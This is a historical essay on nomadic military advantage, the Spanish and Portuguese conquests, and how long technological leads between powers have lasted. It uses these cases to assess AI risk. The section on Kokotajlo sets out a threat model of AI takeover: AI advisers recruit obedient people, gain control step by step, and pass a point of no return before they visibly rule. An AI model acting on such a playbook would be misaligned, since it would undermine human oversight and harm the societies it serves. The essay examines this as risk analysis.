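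- In AD 50, the Han settled the southern Xiongnu inside the frontier to help guard it. In 304, descendants of these settlers founded a state of their own, and by 316 they had taken both of northern China's capitals.
- Sultans of Egypt bought Turkic boys from the steppe and trained them as slave soldiers, called mamluks. In 1250 the mamluks killed the sultan and took power. Ten years later they defeated a Mongol army at Ain Jalut, in Palestine, and they ruled Egypt until 1517.
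- Nurhaci, a vassal of the Ming in Manchuria, united the people later called the Manchus, who both farmed and herded. When rebels took Beijing in 1644, the Ming commander at the eastern end of the Great Wall allied with the Manchus to drive the rebels out. They did so and kept the throne until 1911, as the Qing dynasty.

Egypt probably benefited from the change of rulers, since the new ones kept the Mongols out, but the dynasty that had hired them lost power. The danger could also take a long time to appear. For two and a half centuries after AD 50, a Chinese official could have pointed to the southern Xiongnu as evidence that the policy was working.

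Playing one group against another cost little, but the results were hard to control. The Han helped the southern Xiongnu break the northern Xiongnu in AD 89–91, after which another people, the Xianbei, occupied the empty pastures. The Song fared worse when they joined the Jurchens of Manchuria against the Khitans, and in 1127 they lost northern China to the Jurchens. A century later they joined the Mongols against the Jurchens, and by 1279 the Mongols had conquered the Song too. In each case the Song helped remove a neighbour they knew how to deal with and got a stronger one in its place.

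### Did guns end it?

The familiar explanation that gunpowder ended the mounted archer's advantage seems too simple. Archaeologists have found a gun in Manchuria from the thirteenth century, when nomads were at the height of their power, and the nomadic Dzungar state fell some five hundred years later.

Chase argues that early firearms were ineffective against nomads. They took a long time to reload and were almost useless on horseback, and the foot soldiers who used them could not catch a mounted enemy. States that were mainly worried about the steppe therefore had little reason to improve firearms. Chase uses this to explain why Europeans perfected a weapon the Chinese had invented. Of the regions with the necessary technology, only western Europe and Japan faced no nomads, and guns developed fastest there. In his account, better firearms gave the states near the steppe an advantage over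 the nomads only much later.

Several historians think Chase underrates what guns and similar weapons could do on the steppe frontier. William McNeill, in *The Pursuit of Power* (1982), identified the crossbow as China's main advantage over the nomads. Crossbows, like early guns, were slow to reload, and Chinese commanders reduced the problem with volley fire, in which groups of soldiers take turns to shoot and reload. Noordam collects the evidence for this in *Chinese Volley Fire and Metanarratives of World History* (2023). In 756, for example, a Tang general sent 1,000 crossbowmen in four groups against rebel cavalry, which could not withstand their continuous shooting. By the early sixteenth century, Ming gunners were using the same method from behind rings of wagons. Noordam concludes that cavalry threats were the main stimulus for volley fire in China, whereas Chase's theory suggests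 there would be little innovation with infantry guns there.

The historian Tonio Andrade agrees that the Ming used large numbers of handguns against nomads, but he argues that new ideas came mainly from China's southern coast, where Vietnamese and Portuguese guns arrived and then spread north. According to Reed College, the official Wang Hong defeated the Portuguese and then persuaded the emperor to install guns of their type on the Great Wall.

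De Re Militari's review of *Firearms* objects that Chase neglects politics. It argues that states develop weapons when their survival is at stake, and that nomads threatened China less consistently than France threatened England. The first claim is reasonable, but the second is hard to reconcile with the fact that the Mongols conquered China outright and later captured one of its emperors.

Much of the disagreement is about who improved guns and why, not about what ended the nomads' advantage. On that narrower question, the two sides agree more than they appear to. Crossbows and guns worked well against riders who attacked a wall or a ring of wagons, but armies with these weapons could not force riders to attack. In 99 BC, the Han general Li Ling marched into the steppe with infantry, wagons and crossbows. He held off a much larger Xiongnu army for days, but surrendered after running out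 of arrows.

The nomads could also acquire guns. The Dzungars had muskets in the 1690s, and in the following decades a captured Swedish officer, Johan Gustaf Renat, made cannon for them. These weapons helped the Dzungars less than they should have if firearms alone had ended the nomads' advantage.

### Supplies, borders and a disputed succession

Peter Perdue's *China Marches West* (2005), a history of the Qing conquest of Central Eurasia, puts much more weight on grain. In 1696 the Kangxi emperor led an army across the Gobi desert against Galdan, who withdrew, and the emperor had to turn back because food was running short. A second Qing army intercepted Galdan and beat him with the help of cannon, but the Qing could not yet stay on the steppe after winning a battle there. Galdan died the next year, and the Dzungar state survived for another six decades.

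Chinese governments had long worked on the problem of feeding frontier soldiers. Frog in Well's *Grain supply and military logistics in 18th century China* (2005), which discusses Perdue's book, explains that earlier dynasties had told the soldiers to grow their own food, and that the Ming had let merchants into the salt monopoly in return for bringing grain to the frontier. The Qing paid out cash instead of grain, which gave merchants a reason to carry food to wherever the soldiers were.

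The market this relied on was fragile at first. Gansu, the province through which armies went west, suffered from "bumper crop famines". Grain was cheap after a good harvest, and farmers lacked the capital to store it, so they could have nothing left for the next year. The state built granaries, and trade eventually grew enough for the famines to disappear. By the 1750s, the Qing could stock depots along the routes into Dzungar territory, so their armies no longer had to carry everything from home.

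This explanation calls for some caution, since historians may give supplies a larger role partly because they can measure them so well. Qing officials recorded grain prices in great detail because they worried about feeding the population, and Frog in a Well points out that grain therefore offers the best data on the Qing economy. But Yan You had identified the same supply limit seventeen centuries earlier, and armies ran into it again in the campaigns of the 1690s.

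As Russia expanded, the nomads also lost the places they could retreat to. Crimean Tatars were still able to burn Moscow in 1571, but Russia extended lines of forts into the steppe and employed Cossacks, who had learned to fight much as the nomads did. In treaties of 1689 and 1727, Russia and the Qing agreed on borders and trade, which left the Dzungars little chance of a Russian alliance. Perdue (2000), in *Russia, Central Eurasia, China, Japan, 1500-1700*, judges that independent nomadic states had nearly disappeared by 1700.

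The last of them, the Dzungars, had also become less nomadic. In his 1996 article *Military Mobilization in Seventeenth and Eighteenth-Century China, Russia, and Mongolia*, Perdue describes the struggle as one between three agrarian states, two of which remained by 1760. The Dzungars had brought in farmers and craftsmen and built towns because they needed grain and metal to compete with two empires. This made them richer, but it presumably also gave invaders something to capture, which the Scythians had carefully avoided.

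Finally, the Dzungars divided after their ruler Galdan Tseren died in 1745 and his relatives fought over the succession. Amursana, a nobleman on the losing side, defected to the Qing in 1754 and helped lead their invasion the following year, which met little resistance. He rebelled when the Qing refused to make him ruler of all the western Mongols, and Qing armies returned to destroy the Dzungars as a people. The nineteenth-century historian Wei Yuan estimated that 40% of the Dzungars died of smallpox, Qing soldiers killed 30%, and 20% fled to Russia or to the Kazakhs.

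Nomads had been quarrelling over successions since the time of the Xiongnu, however, and a new power had always emerged afterwards. The quarrel of 1745 explains why the Dzungars fell when they did. The garrisons, farmers and borders that the Qing and Russia then had in place better explain why no other confederation replaced them. Guns also contributed by helping small garrisons hold their forts, but states had had guns for centuries without preventing new confederations from forming.

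One case can't show exactly how much each cause contributed, especially since supplies, borders and guns all improved over the same few generations. It does show that a state can understand an advantage without being able to end it. Yan You explained precisely why Chinese armies failed on the steppe in AD 11, but a solution took until the 1750s. It depended on commercial markets, state granaries and a second empire on the far side of the steppe, none of which his government could have produced by trying harder. The settled states never needed to match the nomads at riding and shooting, which remained as difficult for farmers as before.

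Perdue argues that the Qing had less reason to look for new ways of mobilising money and people after they defeated the Dzungars, and that this contributed to the weaknesses that Europeans exploited in the nineteenth century.

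## Conquests that the weaker side did not reverse in time

The steppe nomads kept their advantage for about two thousand years. Spanish invaders' advantage over the Aztecs and the Incas was greatest for only a few years, before their opponents worked out how to fight horses and steel, yet neither empire ever recovered. A short advantage can have permanent results if its holder gains enough in that time to no longer need it.

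### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Hernán Cortés reached the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519 with eleven ships, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas (1507-1524)*. He had about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztecs ruled several million people from Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000, and took tribute from the surrounding city-states, but they had not conquered the state of Tlaxcala. When Cortés's horsemen tried to capture a few Tlaxcalans, the Tlaxcalans killed two horses and wounded three more. According to HistoryNet, he had misjudged his earlier victories, because most of the Maya he had beaten were conscripts. After more fighting, the Tlaxcalans decided to join him against the Aztecs.

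In November, Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him. The following spring, a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him for leading an illegal expedition. Cortés surprised and defeated it, then took the survivors into his army. Meanwhile, the men he had left in the city massacred nobles at a festival, and the inhabitants rose against them. On the night of 30 June 1520, the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. If Cortés had died that night, historians might now describe his advantage as one that the Aztecs countered within eight months.

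Cortés recovered in Tlaxcala while smallpox spread through the region. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, estimates that Cortés began the final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous warriors. The defenders had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. The city fell in August.

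Francisco Pizarro invaded Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, 62 of them on horseback, about a dozen handguns and four cannon. According to Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas* (2025), some 100,000 ethnic Incas ruled an empire of 8 to 10 million people. Smallpox had killed the emperor and his chosen heir, and two other sons had then fought a four-year war, which one of them, Atahualpa, had just won. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* recounts that Atahualpa met Pizarro on 16 November in the town of Cajamarca, where the Spaniards seized him and massacred his guards. Kokotajlo attributes the killing to a volley of gunfire, but a dozen handguns that took two minutes to reload can't have done much of it, and lances and swords probably did most.

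Pizarro collected a ransom for Atahualpa and executed him anyway. He took the capital, Cuzco, about a year after the ambush and then ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca.

In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, helped his king plan to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its most important ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. He failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513, and secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515, so Kokotajlo's date of 1513 for the plan's completion is too early.

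### Kokotajlo's argument from a modest edge

In 2019 Kokotajlo used a model to explain how a lead in technology might grow. In 2020 he argued that even a small lead might be enough for an AI system to take over the world, in reply to people who thought it would have to become stronger than everybody else combined. The conquistadors were never that strong. They had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and fought one another.

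The conquistadors had better technology, he writes, but they could still be killed, and their gunpowder was limited. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left, so he thinks something besides equipment must have contributed. He guesses that it was strategic and diplomatic skill, which came from experience. Spaniards had been invading islands and coasts for decades, and Pizarro knew what Cortés had done, whereas the Incas had never heard of it.

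He suggested Japan in the 1850s as a later test of this idea. The Dutch had warned the Japanese government that an American fleet was coming, and Japan's leader stayed well away from the visitors. Japan kept its independence. He didn't want to rely too much on this explanation, since Japan was also more united than the Aztec or Inca empires.

Kokotajlo's June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". People tend to obey whoever they expect others to obey, so each victory brings allies for the next fight. Suppose an invader with 500 soldiers defeats a town of 5,000 warriors and recruits half of them. It now has 3,000 soldiers and can attack a larger town. The initial advantage it needs depends on the strength of its first opponent, and hardly at all on the strength of the whole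 region.

For AI, this suggests a contest between groups of people in which one group has AI advisers and wins. By the end, the advisers are in charge, because they can use the people who obey them against those who don't. Kokotajlo suggests that better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda might be enough, without any exotic weapons.

### Smallpox

Critics including Matthew Barnett replied that disease had destroyed these empires, and that the Spaniards had mostly benefited from the result. Kokotajlo had three answers:

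- Afonso succeeded without any help from an epidemic.
- Even if disease had killed 90% of the population, the conquistadors would have defeated opponents a thousand times as numerous instead of ten thousand times.
- Smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had already captured their emperor and allied with Tlaxcala.

Barnett responded to the second answer that a society that loses nine people in ten is much less than a tenth as strong, because nobody knows who is in command. That seems right, but it matters only if losses were that high at the time of the conquests, and historians disagree about this. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa 1994) disputes Francis Brooks's description of the Mexican epidemic of 1520 as "a mild attack of smallpox". It argues that the epidemic was devastating, but that those of 1545–6 and 1577–79 were worse. Much of the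 population decline therefore came too late to explain the fall of Tenochtitlan.

Estimates of smallpox deaths in Peru vary even more. In some accounts, smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Incas' subjects within a few years, while Lakeman gives about 200,000 deaths, which would be 2% or 2.5%. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, the emperor's death mattered more than the number of deaths, because it started the war of succession that Pizarro exploited. But smallpox may only have made that war come sooner, since the Incas expected princes to fight over the throne.

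Kokotajlo at first added a caveat to his conclusion, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three history books. He wrote down predictions before reading the books and graded them afterwards. For example, he had expected steel armour to be the Spaniards' most important technology, but ended up ranking horses first. He also concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50%. A 10% chance of takeover would be alarming, but it only weakly supports the claim that a modest advantage was enough.

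### Who conquered whom

One of the three books was a history by the nineteenth-century author William Prescott. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books, most of which are attempts to move beyond Prescott's kind of story. These historians reject the question of how a few Spaniards beat huge empires as misleading, and ask instead how different groups formed alliances, each for its own reasons. One of them, Stefan Rinke, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among the peoples of Mexico. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, also denies that small numbers of Spaniards brought down empires with stunning speed.

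The numbers support these historians. Kokotajlo estimates that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army, and his figures for May 1521 put the share at about 99%. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, a textbook exercise, adds hundreds of thousands of "passive allies" who helped Cortés by not coming to the Aztecs' defence. Something similar happened in Peru, where the Incas had conquered most of their territory within about 60 years. Cartwright (2016) writes in *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire* that the Incas had not integrated the peoples they ruled, some of whom were keen to rebel.

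Kokotajlo can accept all of this, since recruiting allies is the core of his model, but it makes Spanish cunning look less exceptional. A Tlaxcalan leader in 1521 could reasonably have thought that he was using the Spaniards to destroy an old enemy, just as the Song had hoped to use the Jurchens and then the Mongols. ICT reports that Restall also rejects the idea that the Spaniards won through sheer cunning, because the Aztecs were accomplished diplomats themselves. He attributes the Spanish victory to disease, local political rivalries and Spanish steel.

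The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. They did so slowly, leaving many local rulers in place and continuing to collect the old tribute. Tlaxcala had special privileges. This gradual takeover may be why the allies never revolted together, since they did not all lose their independence in the same year.

### Was the edge modest, and are the cases typical?

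Some military historians think the Spaniards' technological edge was enormous. Steel, cavalry and disciplined infantry had existed in Europe and Asia for many centuries, and a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages in Mexico. But many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. If the edge was large, the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro are poor evidence about small advantages.

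The argument therefore rests more on Afonso, whose enemies had comparable technology and who benefited from neither plague nor civil war. Critics point out that he took ports but did not conquer the empires behind them. Kokotajlo replied that Malacca was a state in its own right, with many more soldiers than Afonso had, and that a force with an advantage at sea naturally wins ports. But this means Afonso's advantage largely ended at the coast. His case shows that a small force can take over the places others depend on for trade, which is worrying in itself, but he came nowhere near complete domination.

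An advantage like Pizarro's did not always produce a conquest. Kokotajlo denied choosing only successes, arguing that the Americas had no third empire of that size. When a listener asked him about failed conquistadors, he mentioned six to a dozen groups that found little and starved. Pedro de Alvarado's attempt on Peru in 1534, the subject of one of the books Dyck reviews, is more informative. Alvarado brought about 500 Spaniards, three times as many as Pizarro had started with, and he had been one of Cortés's captains, so he lacked neither equipment nor experience. He lost many people in the snow of the Andes and then sold his ships and equipment to Pizarro's partner, who had arrived first.

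### Learning too late, and learning in time

Manco Inca escaped from the Spaniards in 1536 and besieged Cuzco with a very large army. When Pizarro sent help from the coast, Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui waited until the horsemen were in narrow gorges, then had his men roll boulders down on them. He destroyed four columns this way. Elsewhere, Manco's men flooded a field so that the horses could hardly move. In *Inca Apocalypse*, which Dyck's essay reviews, R. Alan Covey describes Incas capturing horses and making Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder.

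So the Incas had effective countermeasures less than four years after Cajamarca. But these worked in the mountains, and Pizarro's new capital, Lima, was on the coastal plain. Quizo attacked it, and Spanish cavalry killed him on open ground. The siege of Cuzco also failed, partly because other Andean peoples fought for the Spaniards. Manco withdrew to the forested hills, where he and his successors continued what World History Encyclopedia's *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)* calls a 36-year guerrilla war. Fourie notes in *How did 168 Spanish Conquistadores Capture an Empire?* that the Spaniards killed the last Inca ruler in 1572.

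The Spanish would have been much easier to stop in 1532, when Atahualpa let 168 of them climb into the mountains past his forts and nobody in Peru yet obeyed them. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about AI in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk, and that it could come years before an AI system is visibly in control.

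The Mapuche of southern Chile had more time. Pedro de Valdivia led Spaniards into their country in 1550 and founded several towns. Lautaro, a young Mapuche whom the Spaniards had captured, worked as one of Valdivia's grooms and learned from the work how quickly horses tired. He escaped, and at Tucapel in December 1553 he sent his warriors forward in successive groups, each retreating as a fresh one arrived. The horses got no rest, and the Mapuche killed Valdivia and all his men. Only a limited number of warriors could reach the horsemen at once, so Lautaro lost little by keeping the others back, even though dividing an army like this would be a mistake under Lanchester's square law.

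The Mapuche also used long pikes against cavalry and, within a few decades, had a large cavalry of their own. In 1598 they killed another governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola. By 1604 the Spaniards had lost all seven of their towns south of the Biobío river, and in 1641 they agreed to treat the river as a border. The Chilean army occupied the region between 1861 and 1883, using modern rifles, forts and the telegraph.

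The Mapuche resisted Spanish conquest where the Aztecs and Incas failed because they had no emperor to seize and no tribute system to take over. Each group of families had its own chief, and the groups chose a common leader only for war, so capturing one man did not give the Spaniards control of the others. The Incas had run into the same difficulty when they tried to conquer the Mapuche. In the supervision of AI agents, the counterpart of a captive emperor might be a single administrator account whose instructions every other system follows.

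Forests, rivers and heavy rain also helped the Mapuche, and southern Chile had no silver mines like those of Peru to justify an expensive war. Terrain can't be the whole explanation, because Peru's gorges were at least as dangerous for cavalry. Perhaps the most important difference was that the Mapuche could lose several battles, as they did at first, and still be free to try something else. The Maya, who were also divided among many small states, held out longer than the Aztecs, and their last independent kingdom fell only in 1697. But division can also help an attacker, since it allowed Cortés to find allies.

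### Adwa and Omdurman

Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion even though it was ruled by an emperor. Menelik II had spent years buying modern rifles from France, Russia and even Italy, which claimed Ethiopia as a protectorate before trying to conquer it. At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, the Italian columns lost contact with one another in the mountains, so the Ethiopians could fight them separately. On 2 September 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener fought the army of the Mahdist state, which ruled Sudan, outside Omdurman.

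| | Adwa, 1896 | Omdurman, 1898 |
|---|---|---|
| European-led army | About 17,700 | About 25,800 |
| African army | About 100,000 | About 50,000 |
| Deaths in the European-led army | About 6,000 | 48 |
| Deaths in the African army | Perhaps 4,000 to 7,000 | About 11,000 |

Under the square law, each soldier on the Italian side would have had to be 32 times as effective as an Ethiopian to offset the difference in numbers, which was impossible when most Ethiopians had rifles. For Kitchener's soldiers, the required ratio was less than four, and they had 44 Maxim machine guns and 80 pieces of artillery, about half of them on gunboats. The Mahdists had rifles too, but most were old and short of good ammunition. Their leader rejected a night attack, so his men advanced across open ground in daylight, and few got close enough to do harm.

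The Mahdists had beaten modern armies. In 1883 they destroyed an Egyptian force of about 10,000 under a British officer, and in 1885 they captured Khartoum. Over the following years, their opponents acquired better guns and built a railway across the desert, which solved the kind of supply problem that Yan You's oxen could not. Buying the other side's weapons gave Ethiopia nearly forty more years of independence, but Italy returned in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas and occupied the country until 1941.

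### When better weapons stopped giving control

After 1945, European states lost most of their colonies even though they still had far better weapons. France sent more than 400,000 soldiers to Algeria, while the rebels never had more than a few tens of thousands of fighters inside the country. By 1960 the French had broken up most of the larger rebel units, and in February of that year they tested their first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert. Algeria still became independent in July 1962.

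The bomb was useless because France wanted to govern Algeria, not destroy it. Governing requires clerks, police officers and taxpayers who cooperate, and voters at home who are willing to pay for the soldiers. In India, about a thousand senior officials had administered more than 300 million people with a mostly Indian army. When some 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in February 1946, British officials had to wonder who else would stop obeying. The British left the following year. If Kokotajlo is right that conquest depends on convincing people to obey, British rule in India ended by the reverse process, as people became less willing to obey.

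Rifles had also become cheap, and both the United States and the Soviet Union were at times hostile to the old empires. These changes helped people who were still a large majority in their own countries and could take over a government. Portugal kept Goa for 451 years, until the Indian army took it in 1961.

Mexico became independent from Spain in 1821, three hundred years after the fall of Tenochtitlan. Power went mainly to descendants of the Spanish settlers, and no Aztec ruler returned. About 6% of Mexicans speak an Indigenous language today.

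## How long technological leads between rival powers have lasted

Most of the peoples whom Europeans conquered could buy or capture modern weapons but could not manufacture them. Industrial powers can manufacture them too, so a lead over one should be much shorter. In his thesis, *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, Brow (2017), a US Air Force intelligence officer, tried to find out how long a lead from the "third offset" could last. This was a search for new technology to keep the United States ahead of China and Russia, and the Pentagon then expected to spend at least $18 billion on it over five years. The first offset had been nuclear weapons, and the second was stealth aircraft and precision-guided bombs.

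### Brow's four variables

Brow chose three technologies, early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth, and compared them on four variables:

- Political context covers who the rivals are, how many great powers there are and whether the holder has a definite threat in mind.
- Scientific and industrial capacity is the ability to invent a technology and produce it in quantity. Brow estimates it with an index that averages a country's shares of the world's soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, energy use, population and city dwellers.
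- Security means keeping the technology secret, including from spies.
- Systemic integration is how well the holder combines the technology with its other equipment, its organisation and its strategy.

He took the idea of a demonstration point from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains why some military innovations spread faster than others.

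### Radar, 1940

Radar detects aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them. By 1938 Germany had a radar called Freya that was more accurate than Britain's Chain Home, a line of coastal stations begun in 1935. Germany also had more industry, with an index score of 0.171 in 1940 compared with Britain's 0.094.

Britain gained the advantage anyway, because its government knew it wanted radar to defend against bombers. German aircraft had bombed London in the First World War, and Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding built a system to stop them from doing so again. Radar stations reported to a central command, which sent fighters up only when bombers were on their way, so pilots did not have to patrol around the clock. German units each relied on their own radar and had no such central command. All the radar equipment Britain had installed by the end of 1940 cost about as much as one battleship.

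German commanders had some evidence of British radar but misread it. Their receivers picked up Chain Home's 12-metre waves, but General Wolfgang Martini could not believe that anyone would use such a long wavelength for radar, because German sets used much shorter ones. In July 1940 the German air force's intelligence chief issued a survey of British air defences that left out radar. German aircraft bombed several stations in August and put one out of action, but Hermann Göring, the air force's commander, soon doubted that such attacks were worthwhile. He had seen the masts but did not understand how much British fighters depended on the stations.

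Brow equates the British radar advantage with the Battle of Britain, which he says lasted about nine months in 1940. British historians usually date the battle from 10 July to 31 October, less than four months. In his account, the advantage ended when the Allies went on the offensive and Germany turned its own radars into an effective warning system. But Germany's Freya radar had already detected British bombers approaching Wilhelmshaven in December 1939, and German fighters had shot down about half of them. Radar may have favoured whichever side was defending, which in the summer of 1940 was Britain.

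The case is still useful for thinking about oversight. Britain came out ahead despite its cruder radar and weaker economy because it had worked out who would receive each warning and what they would do next.

### The atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, from the two bombings of Japan in August 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. Most governments learned from Hiroshima that such a bomb was possible. Stalin's government knew earlier, because at least two Soviet spies were working at Los Alamos by January 1945, and Soviet scientists had learned about plutonium in 1943.

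Spying probably shortened the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, but it wasn't the main reason the monopoly ended. Scientists at Los Alamos pointed out in September 1945 that the bomb applied physics already known worldwide, and that other countries could probably build one within a few years. The general running the American project expected the monopoly to last much longer. He was right that the Soviet Union had far less industry, with an index score of about 0.12 in 1946, compared with 0.38 for the United States at the end of the war. But Stalin told his scientists not to worry about cost, and a government can make up for having far fewer total resources by putting one project before everything else.

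The American monopoly on the atomic bomb let the United States send soldiers home while deterring the much larger Soviet army in Europe. Brow also credits it with giving American leaders the confidence to resist when Stalin blockaded Berlin in 1948, though it did not stop him from starting the blockade. Some senior American officials wanted to preserve the monopoly by attacking any country that tried to build a bomb, but the government refused. Of Brow's cases, this one comes closest to a decisive strategic advantage, but it is far from clear that the plan would have worked, since the United States had at most a few dozen bombs in 1947.

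An end date in the mid-1950s for the American nuclear advantage would be at least as reasonable as Brow's, which is the first Soviet test in 1949. Brow chose that date because he thinks the number of weapons stopped mattering once each country could destroy the other. But in 1949 the Soviet Union had exploded only one device and had no missile that could carry one to America. In 1960 it still had only 354 strategic warheads, against 3,127 for the United States.

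He also says that the Soviet Union needed only nine months to match the hydrogen bomb, from November 1952 to August 1953, but the August 1953 device was a simpler design with a small fraction of the power. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb like the American one in November 1955, three years after the Americans.

### Stealth aircraft

By the early 1970s, ground defences were winning their long contest with aircraft. CSET's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* explains that radars could track aircraft from hundreds of miles away, and that Soviet-made defences had inflicted heavy losses on American aircraft in Vietnam and Israeli aircraft in 1973.

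Making aircraft harder to see looked like a poor solution. The distance R at which a radar can detect an aircraft depends on the aircraft's radar cross-section σ, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar waves:

R ∝ σ^(1/4)

Halving a target's radar cross-section shortens the range at which radar can detect it by only about a sixth. Reducing that range to a tenth requires a cross-section 10,000 times smaller. Most designers concluded that reducing it was not worth their time.

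In 1974 engineers at Lockheed, an American aircraft company, began designing an aircraft made of angled flat panels. They could calculate its radar reflections partly because American intelligence had translated a paper by a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, three years earlier. Lockheed won a contract for a prototype in 1976, and the government at first kept the programme's existence secret. Alan Brown, one of the engineers, later said that secrecy also served "to deny an adversary the knowledge that a problem has been solved".

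Brow dates the American lead in stealth aircraft from about 1984, when American intelligence was confident that the Soviet Union was well behind. The US Air Force revealed its F-117 stealth aircraft in 1988 and first used it in combat in Panama in 1989. The Gulf War of 1991 demonstrated the advantage, as F-117s flew 2% of the attack sorties and hit nearly 40% of the strategic targets in Iraq.

Serbia shot down an F-117 in March 1999, but Brow does not think this ended the stealth advantage. The aircraft had been flying the same routes for days, which made it easier to ambush, and the Serbs had not found a reliable method. He dates the advantage's end to 2002, about ten years after China and Russia began responding to what they had seen in Iraq. By then, he argues, both countries were developing layers of missiles, radars and other defences to keep American forces too far away to fight. These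 would make stealth less useful even if the aircraft were no easier to detect, because aircraft also need bases and tankers.

His reasoning is sensible, but his evidence for the exact year is weak. He relies on a Washington think tank's first public papers on these defences, which appeared in 2002. That is when Americans began to worry in public, which could be years before or after the defences became effective. He also claims only that the "universal" advantage ended. Stealth still worked against weaker countries. In June 2025, seven American B-2 bombers attacked Iranian nuclear sites and Iran apparently never fired at them, though Israel had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence.

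The length of the American lead in stealth depends heavily on the dates chosen. It lasted 18 years if counted from 1984 to 2002, but only 13 if counted from the first combat use, in Panama in 1989, and 11 if counted from the Gulf War in 1991. The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the United States still had no rival in stealth. If they were right, the lead lasted at least 30 years after Panama.

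### What three cases can show

Brow ranks integration as the most important of his variables, followed by an unstable political situation. He ranks industrial capacity lower because any serious competitor must have it, and secrecy lower because it gains only a little time. The ranking mostly covers what helps a country gain an advantage. He concludes that how long the advantage lasts depends on whether the rival can match or counter it. He admits that "it depends" is an unsatisfying answer, but it is probably right, and it explains why the same aircraft could have an advantage over Iraq and none over China.

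The ranking is much less secure. Brow chose the cases, judged the variables and set the dates himself, and nobody independently repeated the exercise. His cases also differ in too many ways at once. There were several great powers in 1940, two in 1949 and one after 1991. He bases his conclusion that leads are short in a world with two great powers almost entirely on the atomic bomb, which might have spread just as quickly with any other number of great powers.

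Similarly, stealth's 18-year lead may be due partly to the rival's condition and not only to the quality of the technology. The Soviet Union, which stealth was meant to defeat, collapsed in 1991, and Russia then had little money for new defences. Brow's index doesn't help settle this, because it counts people and steel but not computers, and so puts the Soviet Union ahead of the United States throughout the 1980s.

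Brow may also underrate how much secrecy prolonged the American lead in stealth. The American government announced in 1980 that it had stealth technology, but it did not reveal how small a radar cross-section its engineers had achieved. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman, whom Brow quotes, thinks other countries would have pursued stealth much harder if they had known. Chinese work on a stealth fighter began only in the early 2000s.

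Different cases would have given different durations. Larsen (2018), in *Power and Arms*, notes that the US Navy's mastery of aircraft carriers gave it an advantage throughout the second half of the twentieth century. That is more than twice as long as Brow's longest case.

### HMS Dreadnought and German armour

HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906. She had ten heavy guns, while earlier battleships usually had four, and her turbines made her faster than any of them. In Blanken and Lepore's model, a leading navy can do better by holding such a ship back. But Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, points out in The Diplomat that Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun ship first and were only building more slowly. Britain would probably have lost the lead if it had waited.

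Germany's first dreadnought-type battleship, the Nassau, entered service in October 1909, less than three years after Britain's Dreadnought. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal, which connected its two coasts, because the new battleships were too large for it. That work was not finished until June 1914.

Britain meanwhile kept building, and at the Battle of Jutland in 1916 it had 28 battleships of the new type to Germany's 16. Under Lanchester's square law, each German ship would have had to be three times as good to make up the difference. Britain lost its lead in quality within three years but kept its superiority at sea until the end of the war by outproducing Germany.

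Germany's advantage in armoured warfare came mainly from how it used its tanks. In May 1940 France had more tanks than Germany, and many of them had thicker armour. Germany concentrated its tanks in ten armoured divisions, equipped them with radios and coordinated them with dive bombers, while France spread many of its tanks among the infantry. Germany had demonstrated these methods in Poland eight months earlier, but France did not adapt enough in that time and fell in six weeks.

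An article from the Hoover Institution uses this case to argue that "good ideas travel fast", since the Allies rapidly matched the German methods, though not soon enough to save France. The Soviet Union survived the same kind of attack in 1941 because it had room to retreat and could replace its losses. It formed new tank corps in 1942, built about four times as many armoured vehicles as Germany that year, and in November used the German method to surround a German army at Stalingrad. At Kursk in July 1943, Soviet minefields and anti-tank guns stopped a major German offensive before it could break through, and Germany never regained the initiative in the east.

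| Advantage | First effective use | Demonstration point | First effective answer | End | Duration | Cause of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought's design | December 1906 | 1906 | October 1909 | October 1909 | Just under 3 years | Germany copied it |
| German armoured warfare | September 1939 | September 1939 | December 1941, outside Moscow | July 1943 | Just under 4 years | The Soviet Union copied, countered and outproduced it |
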